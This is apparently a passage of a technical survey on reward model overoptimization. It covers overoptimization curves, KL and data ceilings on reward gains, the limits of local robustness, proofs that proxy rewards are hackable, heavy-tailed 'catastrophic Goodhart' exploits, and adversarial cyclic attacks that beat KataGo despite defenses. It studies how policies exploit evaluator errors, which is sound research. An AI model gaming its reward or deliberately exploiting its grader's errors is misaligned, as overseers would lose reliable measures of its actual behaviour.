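### Smoothness as a source of information

In *Neural Actor-Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) penalize the critic's third or higher derivatives with respect to the action, at randomly chosen states and actions. The penalty relies on an assumption about these derivatives and needs no measured gradients.

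The ripple example shows why this helps. A ripple of height ε and frequency ω has a slope of up to εω and a third derivative of up to εω³. If the third derivative can't exceed K, the slope can't exceed ε^(2/3)K^(1/3). With ε = 0.01 and K = 1, this limit is about 0.05, so small value errors imply small slope errors. The original ripple had a slope error of 10 and a third derivative of 10 million, so its penalty would be large. A straight line has a third derivative of zero, so this penalty doesn't flatten correct slopes as a gradient penalty does, but it also doesn't remove a false tilt of −2x.

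Huang and colleagues prove how fast the errors shrink as the number of samples n grows. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the average squared errors are at most proportional to

$$\text{value: } n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}\qquad\qquad \text{gradient: } n^{-2(\beta-1)/(2\beta+d)}$$

where β measures how smooth the true value function is and d is the number of state and action components together. With β = 3 and d = 20, collecting 100 times as much data reduces the bound on the squared value error by a factor of 2.9, but the bound on the squared gradient error by a factor of only 2.0. Even under favourable assumptions, the gradient takes more data to learn than the value.

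The proof requires the true values to be smooth and the samples to cover the whole range of states and actions. A stepped reward violates the first condition, and the penalty would then blur a real jump. A robot that learns only from its own movements may violate the second, because the critic can have a smooth but wrong slope in any region the robot never visits. In two small simulated environments, the method earned higher average returns than random actions or polynomial critics. On six recorded datasets, its policies' ranking against those of the simpler critics varied by dataset.

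## Telling a better outcome from a slower decline

A policy trained on a hardened evaluator may get a higher gold reward because it found better outputs, or only because it moved more slowly and its gold reward has not yet fallen as far. Unlike a single final score, an overoptimization curve can separate these explanations, because it plots the gold reward against how far optimization has moved the policy.

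### The fitted curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimized policies against them. They measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

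$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The gain comes faster at first with a larger α and erodes sooner with a larger β. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They chose the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

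For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward is d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, where the gold reward peaks at 2.5. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). Halving β doubles both, so in this example the gold reward would peak at 5 when d = 10. These numbers are only illustrative. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Reaching d = 5, which is 25 nats, would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The largest test reached about 10 nats.

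The reinforcement-learning curve is more sensitive to β. It peaks at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), and its height there is β times that distance. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the peak from 1.4 to 5.0 and moves it from a distance of 2.7 to 20.

### The same curve at a different speed

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose ordinary training moves a policy 0.05 per step along the curve d − 0.1d². One alternative follows the same curve at 0.02 per step. Another moves at the original speed but halves β. Their gold rewards would be:

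| Training | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 0 | −20 | 2.5 |
| Slower, same curve | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Same speed, half the β | 3.75 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At step 200, the slower method looks much better than ordinary training, but stopping ordinary training at step 100 would have given a slightly higher reward in half the time. At step 400, the slower method even beats the method with the better curve.

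Four readings separate these cases:

1. **Height of the peak.** A higher peak means that the method found better outputs than ordinary training did at any point.
2. **Position of the peak.** If the height and the KL distance are both unchanged, the policy has probably followed the same curve.
3. **Decline after the peak.** A gentler decline does not improve the best outcome, but it protects a designer who can't measure the intended objective and so doesn't know when to stop.
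4. **Steps to the peak.** If only this number grows, the method has slowed the policy down.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β in reinforcement learning, with α about the same, so gold reward reached a higher peak at a greater distance. A KL penalty, by contrast, did not change the relation between gold reward and KL divergence. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and Coste and colleagues show that a penalty's effect on final performance depends heavily on its weight.

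A method can also change the curve without preventing the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length changed the curve of win rate against KL divergence but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

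### Choosing the axes and the baseline

A plot of gold reward against training steps shows how fast the reward changes, but a change in the learning rate alone can stretch the curve. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence removes this effect, because two policies that follow the same path at different speeds then have the same curve.

KL divergence is still a crude measure of optimization, because it counts harmless and harmful changes alike. Suppose a model uses 1,000 equally good phrasings equally often, and training makes it always use one. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats, although quality hasn't changed. Raising the share of a harmful answer from 1% to 50%, with the other answers keeping their relative frequencies, gives a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so they advise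 against using KL to compare different optimization methods.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, shows how much of each gain in proxy reward is real. On these axes, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. A separate plot of both rewards against KL divergence showed that the KL penalty widened the gap between them, because penalized policies had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold rewards at the same KL divergence.

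Hardening can change the scale of the proxy reward. For instance, a variance penalty lowers the score of every answer on which an ensemble's members disagree. These plots therefore need a common zero and unit. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) recommends reporting proxy and true performance separately, because the gap between them depends on the units and offset. Proxy reward alone also doesn't show where a policy is on its curve. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that held the proxy reward near a threshold, but the gold reward kept changing.

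Each run also has to continue past its peak, since a curve that is still rising shows only the peak's minimum height. Coste and colleagues doubled PPO training to 6,000 steps for their largest reward models because policies learned more slowly from them. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes PPO runs of 15 epochs, long enough for the gold reward under a single reward model to rise and then fall. An ensemble of three output layers on one shared network reached about the same gold reward as three separate networks.

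Kim and Sim kept the original training lengths for the ordinary image methods but tried three sizes for each of their own perturbations, so some of their gain could come from tuning. A fair comparison would try as many settings for the ordinary method as for the hardened one. It would also choose each run's best checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure it on another, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

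Tuning the search, without changing the reward model, can be a strong baseline. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a sample of gold rewards to choose how strongly to select for the proxy score. In a test where the top 5% of proxy scores were misleading, they favoured high-scoring answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With about 50 or more answers per prompt, this earned about 10% more gold reward than plain best-of-n.

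### A gold reward with the same bias

A gold reward can make a method look better than it is if it shares the proxy's errors. Suppose the true value at distance d is d − 0.1d², but the gold reward overrates the policy's answers by 0.05d² because it shares the proxy's bias towards long answers. The measured curve is then d − 0.05d², which peaks at 5 at distance 10, where the true value is zero. A method that halved β from 0.1 to 0.05 would produce the same measured curve.

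Gao and colleagues can't detect such a bias in their experiments, because the gold model also labelled the training data. They call this the main limitation of their work. People, or a judge that didn't label the training data, could check the policies at several points along the curve. Checking only the final policy could miss an error in where the gold reward peaks.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

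Even a perfectly measured peak may be limited by the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the average true reward that a policy can gain over its starting point:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the chance that a given answer suits the current prompt. The rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed.

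The KL part starts from a policy that picks answers without regard to their rewards. A policy whose KL divergence from it is at most K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The data part follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the suitable answers that were compared.

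With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.6, and allowing more than 6.4 nats of KL divergence doesn't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.2.

Within this model, the limit holds however the designer fits the evaluator, so an ensemble or a smoothness penalty trained on the same comparisons can bring a policy closer to the limit but can't raise it. Hardening the evaluator could still prevent the decline. An ideal evaluator would score each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons. The policy's average score would then equal its average true reward, so the curve would level off instead of falling.

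Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward grows with M, the number of training comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained reward models of three sizes on them, and recorded the highest gold reward from best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. A straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward models, 98.9% at 1.7 billion and 97.2% at 4 billion. For the smallest models, a straight line in √M explained only 80.3%.

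These fits support slow growth but don't identify the exact law. For the smallest models, log M fitted almost as well as its square root (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels (95.4% against 95.1%). Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the gain could come from more varied prompts as well as more comparisons. They did not train policies or use human preferences.

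The independence assumption matters most for hardening. Real reward models generalize, so learning that one correct sum is better than a wrong one can help them judge sums that aren't in the data. A pretrained network or a correct assumption about smoothness also adds information that isn't included in M. The ceiling is therefore a reason to doubt large gains from hardening that adds no information, but it doesn't rule out such gains for real evaluators.

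New labels during training can help more directly. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that retraining the reward model on fresh labels in k equal stages adds βd log k to the gold reward. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example with β = 0.5, four stages would raise the reward at d = 2.7 from 1.4 to 3.2. They did not test this result, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances covered in each stage add up to the total distance.

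### Curves that don't rise and then fall

Some curves have no peak to compare. Khalaf and colleagues describe four shapes, which depend on how true quality changes as the proxy score rises:

- Gold reward improves steadily if higher scores always mean better answers.
- It can rise and then fall if the very highest scores are misleading.
- It can fall and then recover if the evaluator ranks ordinary answers badly but recognizes excellent ones.
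- It falls from the start if higher scores always mean worse answers.

If gold reward falls from the start, the peak is at distance zero, and a method that barely moves the policy looks better at every step. If gold reward falls and then recovers, stopping at the first dip would miss the improvement.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward. This needs a further condition, that quality itself turns at most once as the score rises. Suppose the quality of an answer is 10.6u − 19u² + 10u³, where u is the share of answers that score lower. The average quality of the best of n answers is then

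$$\frac{10.6\,n}{n+1}-\frac{19\,n}{n+2}+\frac{10\,n}{n+3}$$

This rises from 1.47 at n = 1 to 1.57 at n = 2, falls to 1.50 at n = 10, then rises to 1.58 at n = 100. So even a clear peak doesn't prove that further optimization can only make things worse.

### Reading the main hardening results

Dai and colleagues provide one of the more complete comparisons. Their method, BSPO, targets answers on which the reward model is unreliable. It estimates which next words the reward model's training data support in each context, and gives all others the lowest possible value. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when every word had support, but on only 58% when some did not. With BSPO, gold reward rose throughout training for all three sizes of reward model, while most of the other methods, including ensembles of four reward models, overoptimized.

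The table applies the four readings to BSPO and to the main results on reward models and design. "No reading" marks a quantity that the comparison does not determine.

| Method | Height of peak | KL divergence at peak | Decline after peak | Steps to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, best-of-n (Coste and colleagues) | Higher final reward | No peak by 8.4 nats with conservative scoring | None seen with conservative scoring | Does not apply |
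| Ensemble, PPO (Coste and colleagues) | Final reward equal or higher | Plotted, but final rewards compared | Smaller; none with a small KL penalty | No reading |
| Averaging the weights of ten models, not six (Ramé and colleagues) | No higher | No reading | Starts later | No reading |
| BSPO (Dai and colleagues) | Highest final reward | Still rising beyond the range where KL penalties failed | None seen | Not reached |
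| Flattened image reward (Kim and Sim) | Higher final scores on other reward models | No reading | Other scores fell in one ordinary run but rose with flattening | No reading |
| Gradient penalty on instructions (Ackermann and colleagues) | Higher win rate, with early stopping | No reading | No reading | No reading |
| COMs, design (Trabucco and colleagues) | Higher | No reading | None over the steps plotted | No reading |
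| PET, no KL penalty (Xu and colleagues) | About equal to an ordinary model with a KL penalty | 114 at the end, against 9 | Avoids the collapse | No reading |
| Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues) | Slightly higher | No reading | Starts later | Two to three times as many |

In best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers, so a smaller divergence can't explain the ensemble's gain. However, Coste and colleagues compared final rewards, so part of the gain may come from the single model's reward falling after its peak. In reinforcement learning, BSPO has the best evidence of a higher outcome, since its gold reward was the highest and was still rising at large KL divergences. But the same gold model labelled the training data, so a shared bias could have raised the whole curve.

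PET helps mainly by protecting against over-optimization. Most of the measured benefit of Adv-RM and the larger weight average comes from delaying the decline. That delay is useful if a designer has to choose the length of training in advance, but early stopping could provide much of the same benefit with less compute.

Critics in robot control don't fit the table because they usually keep learning while the actor trains, so each update changes the objective the actor is optimizing. But the simulator measures the true return, which avoids the problem of a biased gold reward. If researchers froze the critics, as in the test suggested earlier for slope limits, they could take the four readings by plotting the true return against how far the actor's actions have moved from their starting point.

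## Whether local robustness survives unlimited optimization

An overoptimization curve covers only the distances that an experiment reached, and a hardened evaluator that looks safe over that range may fail when a policy moves farther. A simple argument suggests that protection against small changes must eventually run out:

1. The guarantee covers changes up to a fixed radius around known inputs.
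2. An optimizer can take any number of small steps.
3. After enough steps, it is outside every region that the guarantee covers.
4. Outside those regions, nothing constrains how the evaluator ranks inputs.

If all four premises hold, local robustness can't guarantee a good result under unlimited optimization, though the result may still be good.

### A path of 100 steps

Suppose an evaluator is reliable within a distance of 0.5 from a measured design, and gradient ascent takes 100 steps of length 0.1 from that design. If the steps form a straight line, the search reaches the edge of the reliable region after 5 steps. The other 95 steps are outside the region, and the search ends at a distance of 10 from the design, which is 20 times the region's radius.

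Each step is much smaller than the changes the evaluator was trained to resist, so no single step looks suspicious. If the evaluator's slope never exceeds 1, a step of length 0.1 raises the score by at most 0.1, but 100 such steps can raise it by 10.

A path that keeps turning ends closer to its start than a straight one. If every step points in a random direction, the typical distance after n steps is 0.1√n, so the search reaches the edge after about 25 steps and ends at a distance of about 1, which is still twice the radius.

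### Where the premises hold

The first premise describes adversarial training well, but not a Lipschitz limit, which applies everywhere. However, the overstatement that a Lipschitz limit allows does grow with distance.

An evaluator can also remain accurate beyond its radius. Gaziv and colleagues' robust network stayed informative at ten times its training distance. By the same ratio, the evaluator in the example might stay useful up to a distance of 5, or half the path. But when Salvatore and colleagues started from random pixels, they mostly got noise, even with robust classifiers. The guarantee alone doesn't show which outcome to expect.

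The second premise fails if the evaluator has a peak at a distance of 0.3, because gradient ascent with small enough steps stops there, inside the reliable region. Some input spaces are also too small for a long path. Lunar Lander's two engine controls each range from −1 to 1, so regions of radius 0.5 around nine well-placed actions would cover every possible action in a given state. However, every state the robot visits would need the same coverage.

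Coverage becomes much harder with each added dimension, which makes the third premise plausible for most real problems. Covering a ball of radius 10 with balls of radius 0.5 takes at least 20^d balls in d dimensions. That is 400 in two dimensions, 64 million in six and about 10 trillion in ten.

The fourth premise is true of the guarantee but not of the network. The guarantee still holds if we add to the network any function that is zero inside the covered regions, and such a function can rank the inputs outside them in any order. But training doesn't produce these functions at random. A network extends patterns from its data, as the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues did with summary length, so its ranking outside the covered regions can be systematic but wrong.

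The argument therefore shows where the guarantee ends. Beyond that point, the result depends on how the evaluator extrapolates. An optimized input is more likely to give a bad result than a random input equally far away, because the optimizer moves toward inputs that the evaluator overrates.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

A stricter requirement would make an evaluator safe at any distance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

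$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each room's true reward is 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

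This robot has only eight possible policies, but policies that choose actions with adjustable probabilities form a continuous space, where almost no proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open region, meaning some policy and every small adjustment of it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies the same way the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets contain open regions too.

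The proof relies on writing the expected reward as a sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here F counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected reward is linear in these counts. When two linear functions have gradients that point in different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other.

A step that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward can be arbitrarily small, so a proxy can be hackable even inside the radius of a local guarantee. Maximizing a hackable proxy can still give nearly the highest possible true reward. Let the true reward be x and the proxy x + 0.1y. The step (−0.01, 0.2) raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01, so the pair is hackable, but their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.995. If the policy must stay within a distance of 10 from the origin, maximizing the proxy gives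 a true reward of 9.95, compared with a possible 10.

Optimizing a hackable proxy without limit can therefore be almost harmless. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and suggest measuring how likely an optimizer is to find the policies that the proxy misranks. They still consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, and recommend training policies on them in a controlled setting and checking those policies before deployment.

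They also proved that for any finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The same paper extends the theory to learned models of the environment, such as the one MAGE uses to predict the next state. Such a model is exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two policies. Exploitability is again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward on a finite set don't guarantee an unexploitable model. The paper does derive a safe planning horizon, a limit on how far ahead the planner looks, within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur.

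### Limiting the distance traveled

The most direct reply to the argument is to stop the optimizer before it leaves the covered region. On the example path, this means stopping after 5 steps and giving up any improvement beyond that point.

For language models, developers usually limit the KL divergence instead. Aouad and colleagues recommend that this limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the preference data, in line with the ceiling the data place on the possible gain. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify raising the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

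A KL limit still allows the policy to produce a very strange output occasionally. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that these rare outputs can let the policy exploit the evaluator's errors despite the limit if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the error X exceeds t with probability P(X > t) under the starting policy. A new policy gives outputs with errors above t a total probability of c/t, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds about c or more to the average score, while the KL divergence is approximately

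$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

If P(X > t) is 1/t³, the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. If P(X > t) is e^(−t), the two growth rates cancel and the cost stays near c. The table shows the exact cost of adding at least about 5 to the average score this way:

| Threshold t | Share of extreme outputs | KL, tail 1/t³ | KL, tail e^(−t) |
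|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00014 nats | 5.0 nats |

With heavy-tailed reward error, a policy can reach any average score, however high, with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, by very rarely producing extremely overrated outputs. Its other outputs hardly change, so its true quality can stay about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them.

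With light-tailed errors, by contrast, even unlimited optimization can be safe. If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero.

Even light-tailed errors can make strong selection fail if they aren't independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality has a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator makes errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only on outputs whose quality is within 1 of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Still, nearly every output that scores above 10 is an ordinary one with a large error, because a true quality of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9. The average quality of the chosen outputs therefore can't rise much above 1, however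 strict the selection.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked approximately normal for the smaller model on random text and for the larger one on text from a chat model. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards on random text were heavy-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found no way to gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

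These results suggest that the errors were also light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. If so, heavy tails probably do not explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, and that features that wrongly raise the score also make answers worse.

Capping the reward removes the incentive to pursue extreme scores, but it causes a different error when extreme outcomes matter. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

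### Pessimism and new labels

Instead of stopping the optimizer, a designer can lower the evaluator's scores away from the data. If the score rises by 1 per unit along the example path and the designer subtracts 2 per unit beyond the radius of 0.5, the search stops at that radius, as it would under a distance limit. If the designer subtracts only 0.5 per unit, the score keeps rising and the search goes to 10. A penalty can stop the search between these extremes only if its rate grows with distance or it follows the evaluator's real uncertainty. Ensembles underestimate that uncertainty when their members share an error.

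Complete safety would leave nothing to gain. If all a designer knows is the measured values and the objective's Lipschitz constant L, the highest score that is certainly not an overstatement is

$$\max_i\;\big(y_i - L\,\|x-x_i\|\big)$$

where y_i is the value of measured design x_i. This score never exceeds the best measured value, so the safest choice is always a design that the engineer already has. Finding something better requires a further assumption about how the objective behaves, and that assumption may be wrong.

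Collecting labels where the policy goes adds information. On the straight path, measuring a design every 5 steps keeps the search inside a covered region, so 20 measurements are enough for all 100 steps. The number of measurements depends on the length of the path, not the number of dimensions, so it is far smaller than the number needed to cover the whole space.

The labels have to be available during training and correct for unusual outputs, which may be exactly the ones that people misjudge. Correcting the evaluator also changes its gradient, which may lead the search in another wrong direction. The total effort depends on how many such directions there are.

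### Three defenses in Go

The board game Go is a favorable setting for learning how many weaknesses remain after known ones are corrected. The best programs play far better than people, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and a program can resist an attack without playing worse in ordinary games. Researchers had also already found the main weakness, which the cyclic attack exploits. In this attack, an opponent gets the program to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring because the program fails to see the danger. Even amateurs can learn to defend against it.

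Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. To attack a program, the researchers froze it and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary could query the frozen network but had no access to its gradients.

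In the first defense, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that showed the cyclic attack. After this training, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but the researchers fine-tuned that adversary until it won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same attack. The fine-tuning took 8% of the compute used for the defense.

The second defense alternated for nine rounds between training the program against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved program. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

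| Defense | New adversary's wins | Adversary's compute, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 92%, cyclic attack | 8% of the compute for the defense |
| Training on attack positions | 91% at 512 visits, new kind of attack | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 90%, final adversary of the series | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% at 512 visits, fresh adversary | Under 5% |
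| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits | No figure given |

The new kind of attack in the second row leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing back. KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, so these adversaries beat very strong versions of it.

The defenses made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the program beat every earlier adversary in the series. The fresh adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 visits, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The final adversary of the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. After KataGo's developer added examples of newer attacks to its training, another cyclic adversary won 56% of games at the same search level.

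These results closely match the argument from radius to path. Each round of training taught the program to resist the attacks it had seen but not the general rule, so changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it was enough to defeat the program again. People find these differences minor and can handle all the variations.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenses. Training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might therefore be enough to make a model robust. But a policy in training can keep adapting to a frozen reward model, just as an attacker can keep adapting to the frozen Go program.

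### Whether robust grading is the right requirement

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, takes a more radical position in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He argues that robust grading is unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. A grader here is an evaluator that scores an agent's plans.

His standard example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Suppose its only goal is to find the plan that a grader predicts will produce the most diamonds. If the grader mistakenly gave a higher score to a plan that would produce few, the AI would prefer that plan. A more accurate grader is harder to fool, but the AI still has a reason to look for its errors. So the grader has to be right about every plan the AI could think of, including plans designed to exploit its errors.

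Turner would rather have an agent that wants diamonds. Such an agent may also use an imperfect model to predict diamonds, but it has a reason to avoid plans that fool the model, because they would not get it any diamonds. Its values therefore don't need to give the right answer for every imaginable plan, just as a person can care about learning without a perfect definition of it.

Turner's argument concerns an agent's goals, not its training. He accepts that trainers may use an evaluator to reward good behavior, because rewards can shape an agent without becoming its goal. His objection applies most directly to design by gradient ascent, where the only objective is to raise the evaluator's score. It applies less clearly to a policy trained on a reward model, because the policy may not aim for a high score. But training still strengthens whatever behavior scores well, including any exploits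 the policy happens to try.

Critics replied that giving an agent its values and grading its plans are two forms of the same problem. If trainers mistakenly reward pictures of diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures, and it will then pursue them as effectively as it would have pursued diamonds. Preventing this requires accurate judgments of the agent's behavior, which a robust grader also needs.

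Turner answers that trainers need much less accuracy than a grader that an agent maximizes. Trainers only have to judge the situations that occur in training, whereas the grader has to be robust to every plan the agent could find. This difference is real, but it holds only if the values learned from those situations carry over to new ones.

Other replies questioned how strong the grader has to be. It could reject any plan that involves searching for its own weaknesses, and its designers could update it as they find errors. It also has to resist only the errors that this particular agent can find. Defenders of Turner's view point out that a grader-based agent needs two things to go right, since it must pursue the grader's score and the grader must be impossible to exploit, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the right values. The critics agree that the second design has fewer requirements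 but doubt that this makes it easier, because one reliable way of judging plans might solve both problems. It remains unsettled which approach is more promising, and the arguments rest more on thought experiments than on trained systems.

### At the pressures used in practice

Some of these conclusions also hold under limited optimization. Optimization routinely leaves the covered region, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to more than the radius used in training. The Go adversaries needed less compute than the programs they defeated, so they didn't need extreme optimization to win. With ordinary reward models, the gold reward often falls during normal training runs.

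Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies at every level of optimization pressure, but it does not quantify how much true reward a policy would lose. Whether a policy finds a seriously misranked alternative depends on the evaluator's errors and the optimizer.

In the heavy-tail result, the exploit requires only a very small KL divergence, but finding it could take an enormous search. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, outputs with errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion under the starting policy, so random sampling would take about a billion attempts to find one. Training could find one sooner if milder versions of the exploit also score well, since learning each would make the next more likely. If they don't, training at ordinary optimization pressure won't find the exploit.

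A grader needs to be right about every possible plan only when optimization is unlimited. A system that picks the best of 16 answers needs a grader that is reliable on the answers the system's model ordinarily writes. As the optimizer searches more widely, the grader must be reliable on a wider range of answers, so the same grader may be safe with one optimizer and fail with a stronger one.
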